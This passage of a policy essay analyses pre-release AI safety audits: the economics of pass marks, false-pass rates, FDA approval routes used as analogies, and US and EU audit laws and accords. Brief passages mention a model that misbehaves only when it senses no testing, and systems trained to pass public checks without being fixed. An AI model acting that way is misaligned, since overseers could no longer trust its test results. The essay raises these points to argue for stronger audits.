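Companies' attitudes to risk also affect how strict the test must be. A start-up that would go bankrupt if it lost $2 million might refuse a gamble that was slightly profitable on average. Shi and colleagues show that a regulator can set a looser pass mark for such companies. If the regulator wrongly assumes that they don't mind risk, it may set a mark so strict that none of them apply. The largest AI developers can easily afford to lose the price of an audit, so a regulator should not count on caution to deter them.

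### Developers who do not know their own risk

The basic condition assumes that a developer knows whether its system is safe. An AI developer often won't know, and may commission an audit partly to find out.

Suppose a developer thinks its system has a 90 percent chance of being unsafe, and a $2 million audit passes 80 percent of safe systems. If passing would earn the developer $100 million, it would apply even if the audit never passed an unsafe system, because it would still have an 8 percent chance of passing. A pass mark strict enough to deter it would fail more than 80 percent of safe systems, so in practice the regulator has to rely on the audit to catch the unsafe ones. If the audit passed 2 percent of unsafe systems, 18 percent of such developers' systems that passed would be unsafe. Reducing that share to 1 percent would require an audit that passes only about 0.09 percent of unsafe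 systems.

Shi and colleagues calculate the worst case when the regulator doesn't know how confident the developers are. In the same example, with a false-pass rate of 1 percent, up to half of passes could be false. To guarantee that no more than 5 percent of passes are false, the regulator would have to lower the false-pass rate to about 0.1 percent, or a twentieth of *C*/*R*.

Tetenov is more optimistic, finding that *C*/*R* can still be strict enough when companies are uncertain. But that result assumes, among other things, that a product slightly worse than the existing one does only slight harm. This is reasonable for many drugs. For an AI model that might cause a catastrophe, a small chance of a false pass can matter a great deal, so the stricter standard seems safer.

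### Measuring the false-pass rate of an AI audit

A regulator also needs to know an audit's false-pass rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 2 percent would require testing the auditor on about 150 unsafe systems and having it fail them all. For a limit of 0.02 percent, it would take 15,000. Researchers could create unsafe systems by planting faults in ordinary ones, and 150 might be feasible, but making 15,000 realistic and sufficiently different examples would be much harder. The $2 million audit has an advantage here because its higher cost allows a false-pass rate high enough to check.

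Even then, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Also, if the questions in a cheap check are public, a developer can train its system to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. The false-pass rate could then be close to 100 percent, even if the check seemed to work well when its designers first tried it. An auditor who writes new tests and can follow up on odd results is harder to prepare for.

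Tetenov assumes an almost unlimited supply of bad products, which may be too pessimistic for frontier AI. The case for deterring every bad product is strongest under that assumption, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator is unlikely to receive thousands of worthless ones. Tetenov shows that a regulator with some idea of how many good and bad products to expect would choose a looser pass mark than *C*/*R*, accepting a few bad products so that more good ones get through. For frontier models, the possible harm from a single false pass is a strong argument against loosening the pass mark. The assumption of unlimited supply fits small AI products better, since almost anyone can build one on an existing model and pay $20,000 for a check.

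## Cheaper approval routes in medicine, and whether drug-style approval fits AI

A strict test does little good if companies can reach the market by passing an easier one. The FDA regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and the law lets most devices onto the market by a route much cheaper than a clinical trial.

### Two routes for medical devices

A high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, normally needs premarket approval (PMA). The company has to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which usually takes clinical trials. Under the cheaper route, named 510(k) after a section of the law, the company only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate.

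The fees below come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, and the times and numbers come from its *Performance Report to Congress*.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| New tests on patients | Not generally required | Usually required |
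| Standard fee from October 2026 | $28,653 | $636,732 |
| Fee for a small business | $7,163 | $159,183 |
| Average time to a decision (applications from fiscal year 2023) | 127 days | 302 days |
| Applications in fiscal year 2025 | 4,151 | 90 |

The fees differ much less than the costs of evidence do, because a company seeking a PMA usually also has to pay for trials.

Companies cannot simply pick the cheaper route, because the law requires PMA for the riskiest devices. Most devices are less risky, so the table doesn't show that thousands of companies avoided a trial. But a company can influence which route applies by designing its product to resemble an existing one. It may also gain by letting a competitor go first. A new kind of device with moderate risk and no predicate can go through a third route, De Novo, for a $191,020 fee. Once the FDA has accepted that device, later companies can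 use it as their predicate and pay $28,653.

A chain of predicates can also lead a long way from the original device. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, calls this "predicate creep" in *Safe before sale* (2023). Suppose the regulator tolerates an error rate up to 10 percent higher than the predicate's. After ten generations, a device could make 2.6 times as many errors as the first one, even though every comparison looked close.

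The FDA sometimes moves a whole category of products to the cheaper route, as it did for hepatitis B tests in 2025 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *U.S. FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report on Medical Device Regulatory Activities*). This can be sensible when regulators have years of experience with a product and know how it fails.

### AI devices and early recalls

Nearly all AI medical devices in the US were cleared through 510(k). IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's public list in September 2026, and 1,553 of them (96 percent) had 510(k) clearance. The share was similar two years earlier, at 877 of 903 devices (RAPS, 2025). About three-quarters of those 903 were for radiology.

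In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) investigated whether devices with less evidence were more likely to be recalled. In November 2024 they matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. They used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those tested on existing patient data, and those tested in a prospective trial, which collects new data.

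Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3 percent. Some devices had several recalls, so there were 182 in all, of which 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. For example, if companies recalled 4 percent of devices with reported validation, they would recall about 10 percent of the others.

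The study can't show that missing trials caused the recalls. Companies may do less testing on the kinds of device that are more prone to faults, and adjusting for medical specialty only partly corrects for this. A company might also have tested a device without the public summary mentioning it. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, and they had little follow-up on devices cleared after 2022. With only 60 recalled devices, the size of the effect is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

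Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch sooner. However, a recall happens only if somebody notices the fault, and large companies may notice more faults because they sell more units and have more staff looking for them.

Trials before sale would not catch every problem. Healthcare Brew cites a review that found even AI programs with strong clinical data often do worse in varied real-world settings. Recalls can also be slow. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

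### Approval first, proof later

Drugs also have a faster route, called accelerated approval. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate end point, which the AI Now Institute defines as indirect evidence of the outcome that doctors want. For example, a cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink, because waiting to see whether patients live longer would take years. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial while the drug is on sale.

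Once the drug is on sale, though, the company has less reason to hurry. If it makes $200 million a year in profit from the drug and thinks the confirmatory trial has a 50 percent chance of failing, finishing the trial a year late is worth $100 million on average. Recruiting also becomes harder, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial where they might get a placebo.

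Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, won accelerated approval in 2011. Eight years later, in 2019, the confirmatory trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023. In 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval, and made it easier to withdraw a drug if the company doesn't complete the trial diligently.

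Lee and colleagues suggest a stronger rule for AI devices, under which a clearance would lapse unless the company supplied confirmatory data in time. Under accelerated approval, a drug stays on sale until the FDA acts, so the company benefits from delay, whereas under this rule it would lose sales. A regulator could apply the same rule to an AI model approved on thin evidence, as long as the developer could still take the model out of service.

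### Proposals for an approval agency for AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator to approve general-purpose AI models before wide release. It interviewed 20 experts and concluded that these models are at least as complex and novel as the medical devices the FDA classes as highest-risk, and that their risks may be just as severe. Developers would submit the results of their own tests, outside audits and small-scale trials, and the regulator would decide whether those results were good enough.

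One objection is that there is no agreement on what a safe model must do. In response, the institute proposes starting with light approval requirements and strong disclosure requirements, then setting firmer standards as the regulator learns. The FDA also developed its standards gradually after 1962. But customers might mistake an early, lenient approval for proof of safety, so the regulator would have to say clearly how little it had established.

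The AI Now Institute neither endorses nor rejects a new agency. It argues that a regulator has the most power just before a product goes on sale, when the company most wants something from the regulator, and considerably less afterwards. It also credits the FDA with making companies produce knowledge about how drugs work, which benefited the whole field.

However, the institute thinks the FDA's methods suit particular applications better than the general-purpose models underneath them. A regulator can test whether a program finds tumours in scans, but may be unable to list in advance every way a general model could cause harm. For those models, the institute suggests looking at how financial regulators deal with risks to a whole system. It also points out that doctors can decline to prescribe an approved drug and insurers can decline to pay for it, while AI has few equivalent safeguards.

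*Certified Safe* (2024) takes aviation as its model instead. In its scheme, a developer would need permission before starting a very large training run, and permission would depend on agreed safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. If the experiments succeeded, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could release the model and what the developer must monitor afterwards.

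Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They see a weak fit in several places: the regulated product is hard to define precisely, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread beyond the original product, and many companies help build and run an AI system.

### Where AI differs from a drug

**Models change after release.** A drug's formula usually stays the same, but a developer may alter its AI model every few weeks. This looks manageable because device regulators already deal with frequent changes. Fitzgerald counted 41 new PMAs in 2025, compared with 2,210 supplements for changes to devices that already had one. Fees range from $10,188 for the simplest notice to $509,386 for a major change that needs substantial clinical data.

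Reviewing every change would still be too slow for AI, since even the FDA's quickest target for reviewing a PMA supplement is 90 days. But the Ada Lovelace Institute describes a shortcut called a predetermined change control plan, in which a company says in advance which changes it expects to make and then doesn't need a new approval for each one. An AI developer could get permission this way to retrain a safety filter, provided each new version passes an agreed set of tests. Letting the model send email for the first time would need a separate review. To avoid predicate creep, the regulator should compare each version with the original standard as well as with the previous version.

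**AI models have open-ended uses.** A company asks the FDA to approve a drug for a particular disease, but people use the same chatbot to write poems, fix software and ask about chest pain. No regulator could test every use, so a certificate could not justifiably call a general-purpose model safe without specifying the uses it covers.

A regulator could still certify a model more narrowly, by testing it for a short list of severe dangers, such as help with making pathogens. The agencies that oversee hospitals or banks would decide whether to approve its use there. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes this kind of division, with a second approval for high-risk applications. The main weakness is that neither the regulator nor the agencies would test for a danger nobody has thought of.

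AI safety audits have no natural control group, but for some risks researchers can create a comparison group like the one in a drug trial. To test whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, they could randomly assign half the novices to use the model and half to use only a search engine, then give both groups a harmless task that needs the same skills.

This doesn't work for effects on a whole society, such as a change in how people get their news, because there may be no comparable group that the model hasn't affected. But approval doesn't always need a control group. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a new aircraft after testing it under heavy loads and in extreme conditions. A regulator could similarly require an AI developer to show that its model stays within a fixed limit. Without a control group, the regulator would have to choose the tests carefully.

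**The worst harms are rare.** Drug trials are also bad at finding rare harms. By the rule of three, if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the trial can only rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000. Regulators rely on doctors to report rarer side effects after the drug goes on sale. This is tolerable because such harms usually affect one patient at a time, and the FDA can act after the first reports, but that would be too late if an AI model helped someone start a pandemic.

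Testing a model's abilities avoids part of the problem. Very few users will ever try to make a pathogen, but experts can test directly whether a model gives competent help to someone who does. Testing works less well when the danger is that the model itself will misbehave on rare occasions, perhaps only when it detects no sign of testing. No affordable number of clean runs can rule that out, so an approval based on test runs alone would offer much less assurance against catastrophe than people might expect. The regulator would also need evidence about how the developer trained the model and limits its actions.

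**An AI model can be dangerous before it is sold.** Before a drug goes on sale, it mostly endangers trial participants, and the FDA has to allow those trials. An AI developer can run a new model inside the company for months without anyone's permission. During that time, the model might take harmful actions on the company's own systems, or a foreign government might steal its weights.

A rule that applies only to sales also gives the developer a weaker incentive to win approval. Suppose a model would earn $100 million from customers and is worth another $60 million to the developer because it speeds up its own research. If the regulator refuses to approve the model, the developer still has the $60 million, whereas a drug company has nothing comparable when its drug fails.

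For this reason, a rule that only covers sales would not work, at least for frontier AI. The regulator would have to be involved before training or internal use, as *Certified Safe* proposes. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than one covering sales, because few people can see what a company runs on its own computers. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned use, including internal use, among its main challenges, and recommends protecting whistleblowers and finding better ways to track large-scale computing.

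**Open weights cannot be recalled.** If a drug proves dangerous, pharmacies can stop selling it and return their stock, but once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people may have copies. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to be able to make hosting sites suspend dangerous models. That would slow their spread but would not remove copies from private computers, and a national regulator has little power over hosting sites abroad.

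Any scheme that approves a model provisionally and corrects mistakes later therefore fails once the weights are public. A regulator could still require approval before the weights are released, but it should demand stronger evidence than for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Auditors should test what the model can do with its safeguards removed. The regulator could also require a period in which people can use the model only through the developer's servers, so that some problems appear while the developer can still withdraw it.

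### The burden on small developers

The cost of approval could keep small companies out of the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that the cost of trials has this effect in medicine. This can lead to few competitors, high prices and a focus on the most profitable products. A $2 million audit would equal 2 percent of the value of a $100 million release, but 40 percent of a $5 million one.

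Some critics oppose any approval requirement for AI. The AI Now Institute quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call licensing and similar proposals a recipe for "technological stagnation". It also notes that Microsoft lobbied for a licensing scheme and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency to a Senate committee. Large companies may sincerely think licensing would make AI safer, but they would also benefit if it kept out competitors.

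A threshold is the simplest way to spare small developers from the approval process. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. By 2024, the most capable models cost over $100 million to train, so a high threshold would exempt almost every start-up.

A computing-power threshold might also exempt dangerous models. The AI Now Institute complains that the threshold in a US executive order was just above the largest model then in use, so it covered none of the models in use. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a quarter each year, after two years developers could match a model at the threshold with a sixteenth of the computing power. The regulator would have to either keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in smaller companies,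 or test some models below it for dangerous abilities.

Regulators could also set fees and requirements by tier. The FDA gives small businesses a 75 percent discount on its main device fees, though this helps little if they also need an expensive trial. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that policymakers consider lighter requirements for small companies with fewer users. Like staged release, this makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, but not for those that a single user could cause. The institute leaves open whether small companies should be able to develop and sell technologies with such severe risks. It would be safer to base tiers on what a model can do than on the size of its developer.

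Most small AI companies build on someone else's model, so they could rely on an approval its developer already has. The FDA does something similar when it speeds up the review of a component it has examined before. If 500 start-ups built products on the same model and each needed a $2 million audit, the total would be $1 billion. One $2 million audit of the model, plus a $20,000 check of each start-up's changes, would cost $12 million. The checks would have to cover any new tools and altered filters.

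Public money or a levy could help the remaining small developers, which train powerful models themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that developers above a certain size pay part of the regulator's costs, and that outside evaluators get access to government computers. The AI Now Institute worries that auditors face a conflict of interest when they have to rent computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to test those companies' products. Access to government computers would also reduce that conflict.

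Subsidies make it cheaper for developers to submit systems they know to be unsafe, but this matters less for small developers. Suppose a levy paid $1.9 million of the $2 million audit for a start-up whose release was worth $5 million. The start-up would pay $100,000, or 2 percent of what it stood to gain, so a false-pass rate below 2 percent would still deter it from submitting an unsafe system. For a $100 million release, the same subsidy would lower that threshold from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, which is a good reason to reserve subsidies for developers with little to gain from a false pass.

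## Which AI audits laws and government agreements require

As of early December 2026, no US law requires a developer to pass an outside audit before releasing a general-purpose AI model, but several laws and agreements call for some kind of outside examination. They differ in whether the examination is compulsory, who may carry it out, what the examiner can see, what the public can read, and whether a bad result restricts what the developer can do.

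| Regime | Compulsory? | Who examines | Access | Published | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | An "independent" auditor or evaluator | Not defined | Reports go to a board committee | No |
| US pre-release testing | No | Federal government | The model, for up to a month | The framework is confidential | No legal power to block |
| Illinois law | Yes, every year | Independent third party | Rules in the law | Audit results, under rules in the law | Release depends on publishing a report, not on a pass |
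| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | "Adequate" access | Summaries, where needed | Not automatically, but the European Commission can step in |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | For some systems, from late 2027 | Testing firms approved by a national authority | Documents and data, and the model if necessary | A mark on the product | Yes |

### The White House accord

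The agreement that covers most of the leading developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

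webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

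The external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company decides that staff must review every warning from its monitoring software within three days. An auditor who looks at 25 warnings and finds that staff reviewed them all in time can report that this control works. The auditor does not have to ask whether three days is fast enough, or whether the company is monitoring for the right things. A SOC 2 report on a software company's security has a similar limit.

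In December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Choose and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
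| Settle the minimum standards those controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and check its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

There is no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet its deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December. It would then have another month to settle the standards for the controls the auditor will check. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the White House wrote only that companies "will aim" to meet the dates, that there are no clear penalties for missing them, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover.

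Even a willing company could not get a rigorous audit done by the end of the year. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took eleven weeks and covered a narrower subject than the accord does. Doing studies of that size for all six companies at once would require about 15 full-time specialists, who are already in short supply.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and an auditor might review controls that it helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would gain from rules favouring accredited auditors. But the accord is only two pages long, and anyone who reads it can see that the definitions are missing.

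The companies may still buy more rigorous audits than required. There are only six companies, and one that hired an unknown firm for a week would risk bad publicity. The signatories also wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, and a company that already had serious audits would find such a law easier to follow. However, the auditors report to a board committee, so the public might learn little more than the auditor's name.

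### Voluntary testing by the federal government

The US government also examines some models itself, and an executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a framework for this. Newsday (2026) reports that the government can vet the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), security agencies could get early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, but the government can't use the order to approve or block a release.

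Government testers have no client to lose, and they may know more than private auditors about real threats. But the White House's AI framework is confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish it. Until it is published, a hospital or insurer cannot tell what the government tested or how good a result had to be, so it has little reason to rely on the results.

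The review may be harder to refuse than the order implies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A developer that hopes for government contracts might well delay a model if officials objected to it. This pressure could prevent a dangerous release, but it creates little demand for private audits, because a developer cannot buy an audit designed to satisfy the government without knowing what would satisfy it.

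### Illinois, California and Virginia

Illinois has created more reliable demand for audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year and to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that offered suggestions on the bill's wording, describes the law in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California and New York have similar laws on frontier models, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that only the Illinois law requires third-party audits.

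A yearly audit is a poor check on individual models, since a developer may release several between one audit and the next.

The quality of the Illinois audits will depend partly on the standard auditors use. Suppose developer A promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model for help with pathogens, while developer B promises only to "consider" biological risks. If auditors check only whether each company kept its promises, developer B can pass with much less work. Such audits could encourage developers to promise less. The state could prevent this by setting minimum requirements for what frameworks contain and asking auditors to judge whether each company's safeguards are adequate.

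California has started by regulating the auditors. A new law, SB 813, asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI developers. Another new law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's legislators have told a state commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a law, which they could consider in early 2027.

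A registry can prevent some of the confusion that followed New York City's Local Law 144, under which employers, vendors and auditors largely decided for themselves who counted as independent. But it will not raise audit quality if almost anyone can register. Strict registration requirements would raise quality more, though at first they would leave fewer auditors to choose from. California has not required frontier developers to hire the auditors it registers, so demand for those auditors will have to come from something other than a state requirement.

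### Private auditors in the federal bills

Congress has not yet passed an audit requirement. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, including one that would require outside audits of advanced AI developers. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills will lapse unless members reintroduce them.

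Two of the proposals would give independent verification organisations (IVOs) a central role. Staff at Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, say in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that they developed it about a decade ago. The model is much like the regulatory markets that Clark and Hadfield proposed, because in both a government licenses private bodies and each developer has to use one.

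The earlier proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft from June. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Cybersecurity Dive reports that these developers would have to retain a licensed IVO, and that a federal centre for AI standards would certify the IVOs.

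Under the draft, an IVO would check whether the developer had followed the law's transparency rules and whether its safeguards were good enough. Checking the safeguards could require a rigorous audit, but the draft counts them as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of property damage.

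A model could meet this standard and still be very dangerous. A model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected damage would be only $50 billion. Nobody can estimate the benefits or the expected damage precisely, so a developer could press its auditor to accept optimistic estimates.

The audit sections would also expire after three years, according to DLA Piper. An audit firm might spend much of that time training staff and learning how its first clients work. Contract research firms could count on continued work under the 1962 drug law, but an audit firm would be less willing to invest if its market might disappear in 2030.

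In July, the same sponsors and others introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which separates the two tasks. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that a developer's duties would depend on its size. In the July text, the two examinations work as follows:

| | Compliance audit | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
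| Developer's revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Developer's AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| What the examiner judges | Whether the developer follows its own published framework | Whether its framework, governance and safeguards are adequate |
| Who may do it | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | A licensed IVO that has shown its independence from the AI industry |

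The compliance audit is annual, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. Regulations would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and developer B's vague promise might not meet them. The framework must also cover decisions about using a model inside the company.

A developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold to face either duty. A developer that spent $20 billion on AI but sold nothing would need neither examination, even though its models could be as dangerous as any other developer's. The July text also lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them, so increasingly powerful models could go unexamined as training gets cheaper.

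For the largest developers, the most promising clause requires the regulator to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO can keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, but the developer failed to act. This gives the IVO a good reason to report bad news. The clause is close to the "vigilant incentive" in Bova and colleagues' model, which rewards a private regulator unless the government finds that it missed something.

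As in the model, this works only if the government has its own way to find what IVOs miss. Revoking a licence could also leave several developers without an auditor, so a regulator might hesitate to do it when few other auditors could take over.

Each IVO would propose its own tests and methods when applying for a licence, and the regulator would have to find every part of the plan adequate. This allows methods to improve as models change, but IVOs could also attract clients by proposing the least demanding plan the regulator will accept, so the minimum requirements matter a good deal.

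The July text is also unclear about what counts as independence. It lets a developer pay for a compliance audit but bans financial interests between the developer and the auditor, and it leaves detailed rules on IVOs' funding to the regulator. The regulator would have to decide whether an evaluator could accept free tokens, as METR does, or employ someone who owns shares in an AI company.

### Federal approval and government evaluators

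By December, Congress had stronger proposals. Hashim and colleagues compare a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer bills, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the annual audits in Illinois could continue.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. A power to block a model still gives its developer some reason to collect good evidence, but the developer would have to guess how much evidence the regulator would want. If the government rarely used the power, the developer might think a cheap audit was worth the risk.

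Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to drug regulation, because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. The law would still need separate rules for internal use.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could have the deep access that a rigorous audit needs, and developers could not replace them with more lenient ones. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Developers would then bear more of the harm, so they would gain more from finding faults early. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months.

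Many advocacy groups want something closer to these two bills than to the White House accord. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and examinations before companies use models internally. These groups can show that such a law has political support, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes that Congress has introduced many AI bills and enacted few of them.

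### External evaluation under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale accidents or help with weapons. In 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined that year, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it follows the Act.

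Like several US laws, the Code starts with a safety framework that each developer writes for itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments appear repeatedly in US and foreign rules for frontier AI. The Code goes further and calls for independent evaluators to test a model in addition to the developer's own staff. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and experience testing models, and they must keep the developer's secrets safe.

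A developer can do without independent external evaluators if it searches early and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of a reasonable search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that goes without these evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

This exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but a developer partly controls whether its search succeeds. If it offers $50,000 and three weeks for work that would normally cost $2 million and take three months, the best evaluators will probably turn it down. The European Commission could discourage this by asking to see the developer's terms and refusing to count an unreasonable offer as a search.

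The Code also exempts a model that is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. This resembles the predicate route for medical devices. The exemption saves money on minor or weaker models, but someone has to check that the comparison is fair.

The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or have the developer withdraw it. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion. But a developer can still legally release a model after a worrying external evaluation if it can justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable. The rigor of the evaluations developers buy will therefore depend on how closely the Commission questions weak ones.

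### Conformity assessment for high-risk AI in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and education. Before selling one, a company must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. In most of these areas, the company does the assessment itself, so a developer of hiring software would not need an outside auditor under this rule. An employer using the same software in New York City may need one every year.

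Outside examiners have a larger role in two cases. A company selling certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition software, must use an approved testing firm, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied official technical standards. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through the assessment the product already needs, which a notified body often carries out.

Where a notified body must assess a product, the company cannot legally sell it without that body's certificate, which is a much stronger incentive than the accord provides. But the company can usually choose which body to pay, which creates some of the same temptation to be lenient that New York's emissions garages have. National authorities supervise notified bodies and can withdraw their approval.

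These requirements are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 summary, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay gives officials time to finish the technical standards, but testing firms can't expect much work until later.

### The industry's plan for a standards body

Developers may also create their own examiner. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who took as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers in the US.

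If AI developers shared one auditing body instead of each buying its own audits, none could shop around for a lenient examiner or gain an advantage by paying for less auditing. But the members would control the body's budget and standards, and with only a few members, losing one could threaten its survival.

The comparison with FINRA is also limited because a voluntary AI body could not stop a developer from leaving after a bad result. US law requires most stockbrokers to belong to FINRA, which can expel them, and a government agency oversees FINRA.

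Musk has suggested that rival companies test each other's models. A rival would not want to flatter a competitor's product, but it might exaggerate faults, learn valuable secrets, or go easy in the hope that the competitor would do the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to give outside teams "employee-like access", which would suit a rigorous audit much better. OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, which Rubio-Licht says would require developers to embed outside evaluators.

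Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Someone also has to set measurement standards, report failed results to the people affected and make the company fix the faults. Otherwise, Bogen warned, the evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise".

### What the cheapest acceptable audit would be

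A developer that sees an audit as a formality will buy the cheapest one that counts, so it matters which audits each regime would reject. In the earlier example, a developer chooses between a $20,000 check and a $2 million audit for a release worth $100 million. Under the White House accord, the check would save the developer $1.98 million, and nobody has the power to reject it.

Illinois requires the developer to buy an audit, so it can no longer go without one, but it can still choose a poor audit over a good one. It would still choose the $20,000 check unless the state refused to accept it. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit has the same weakness, although the auditor would need some expertise.

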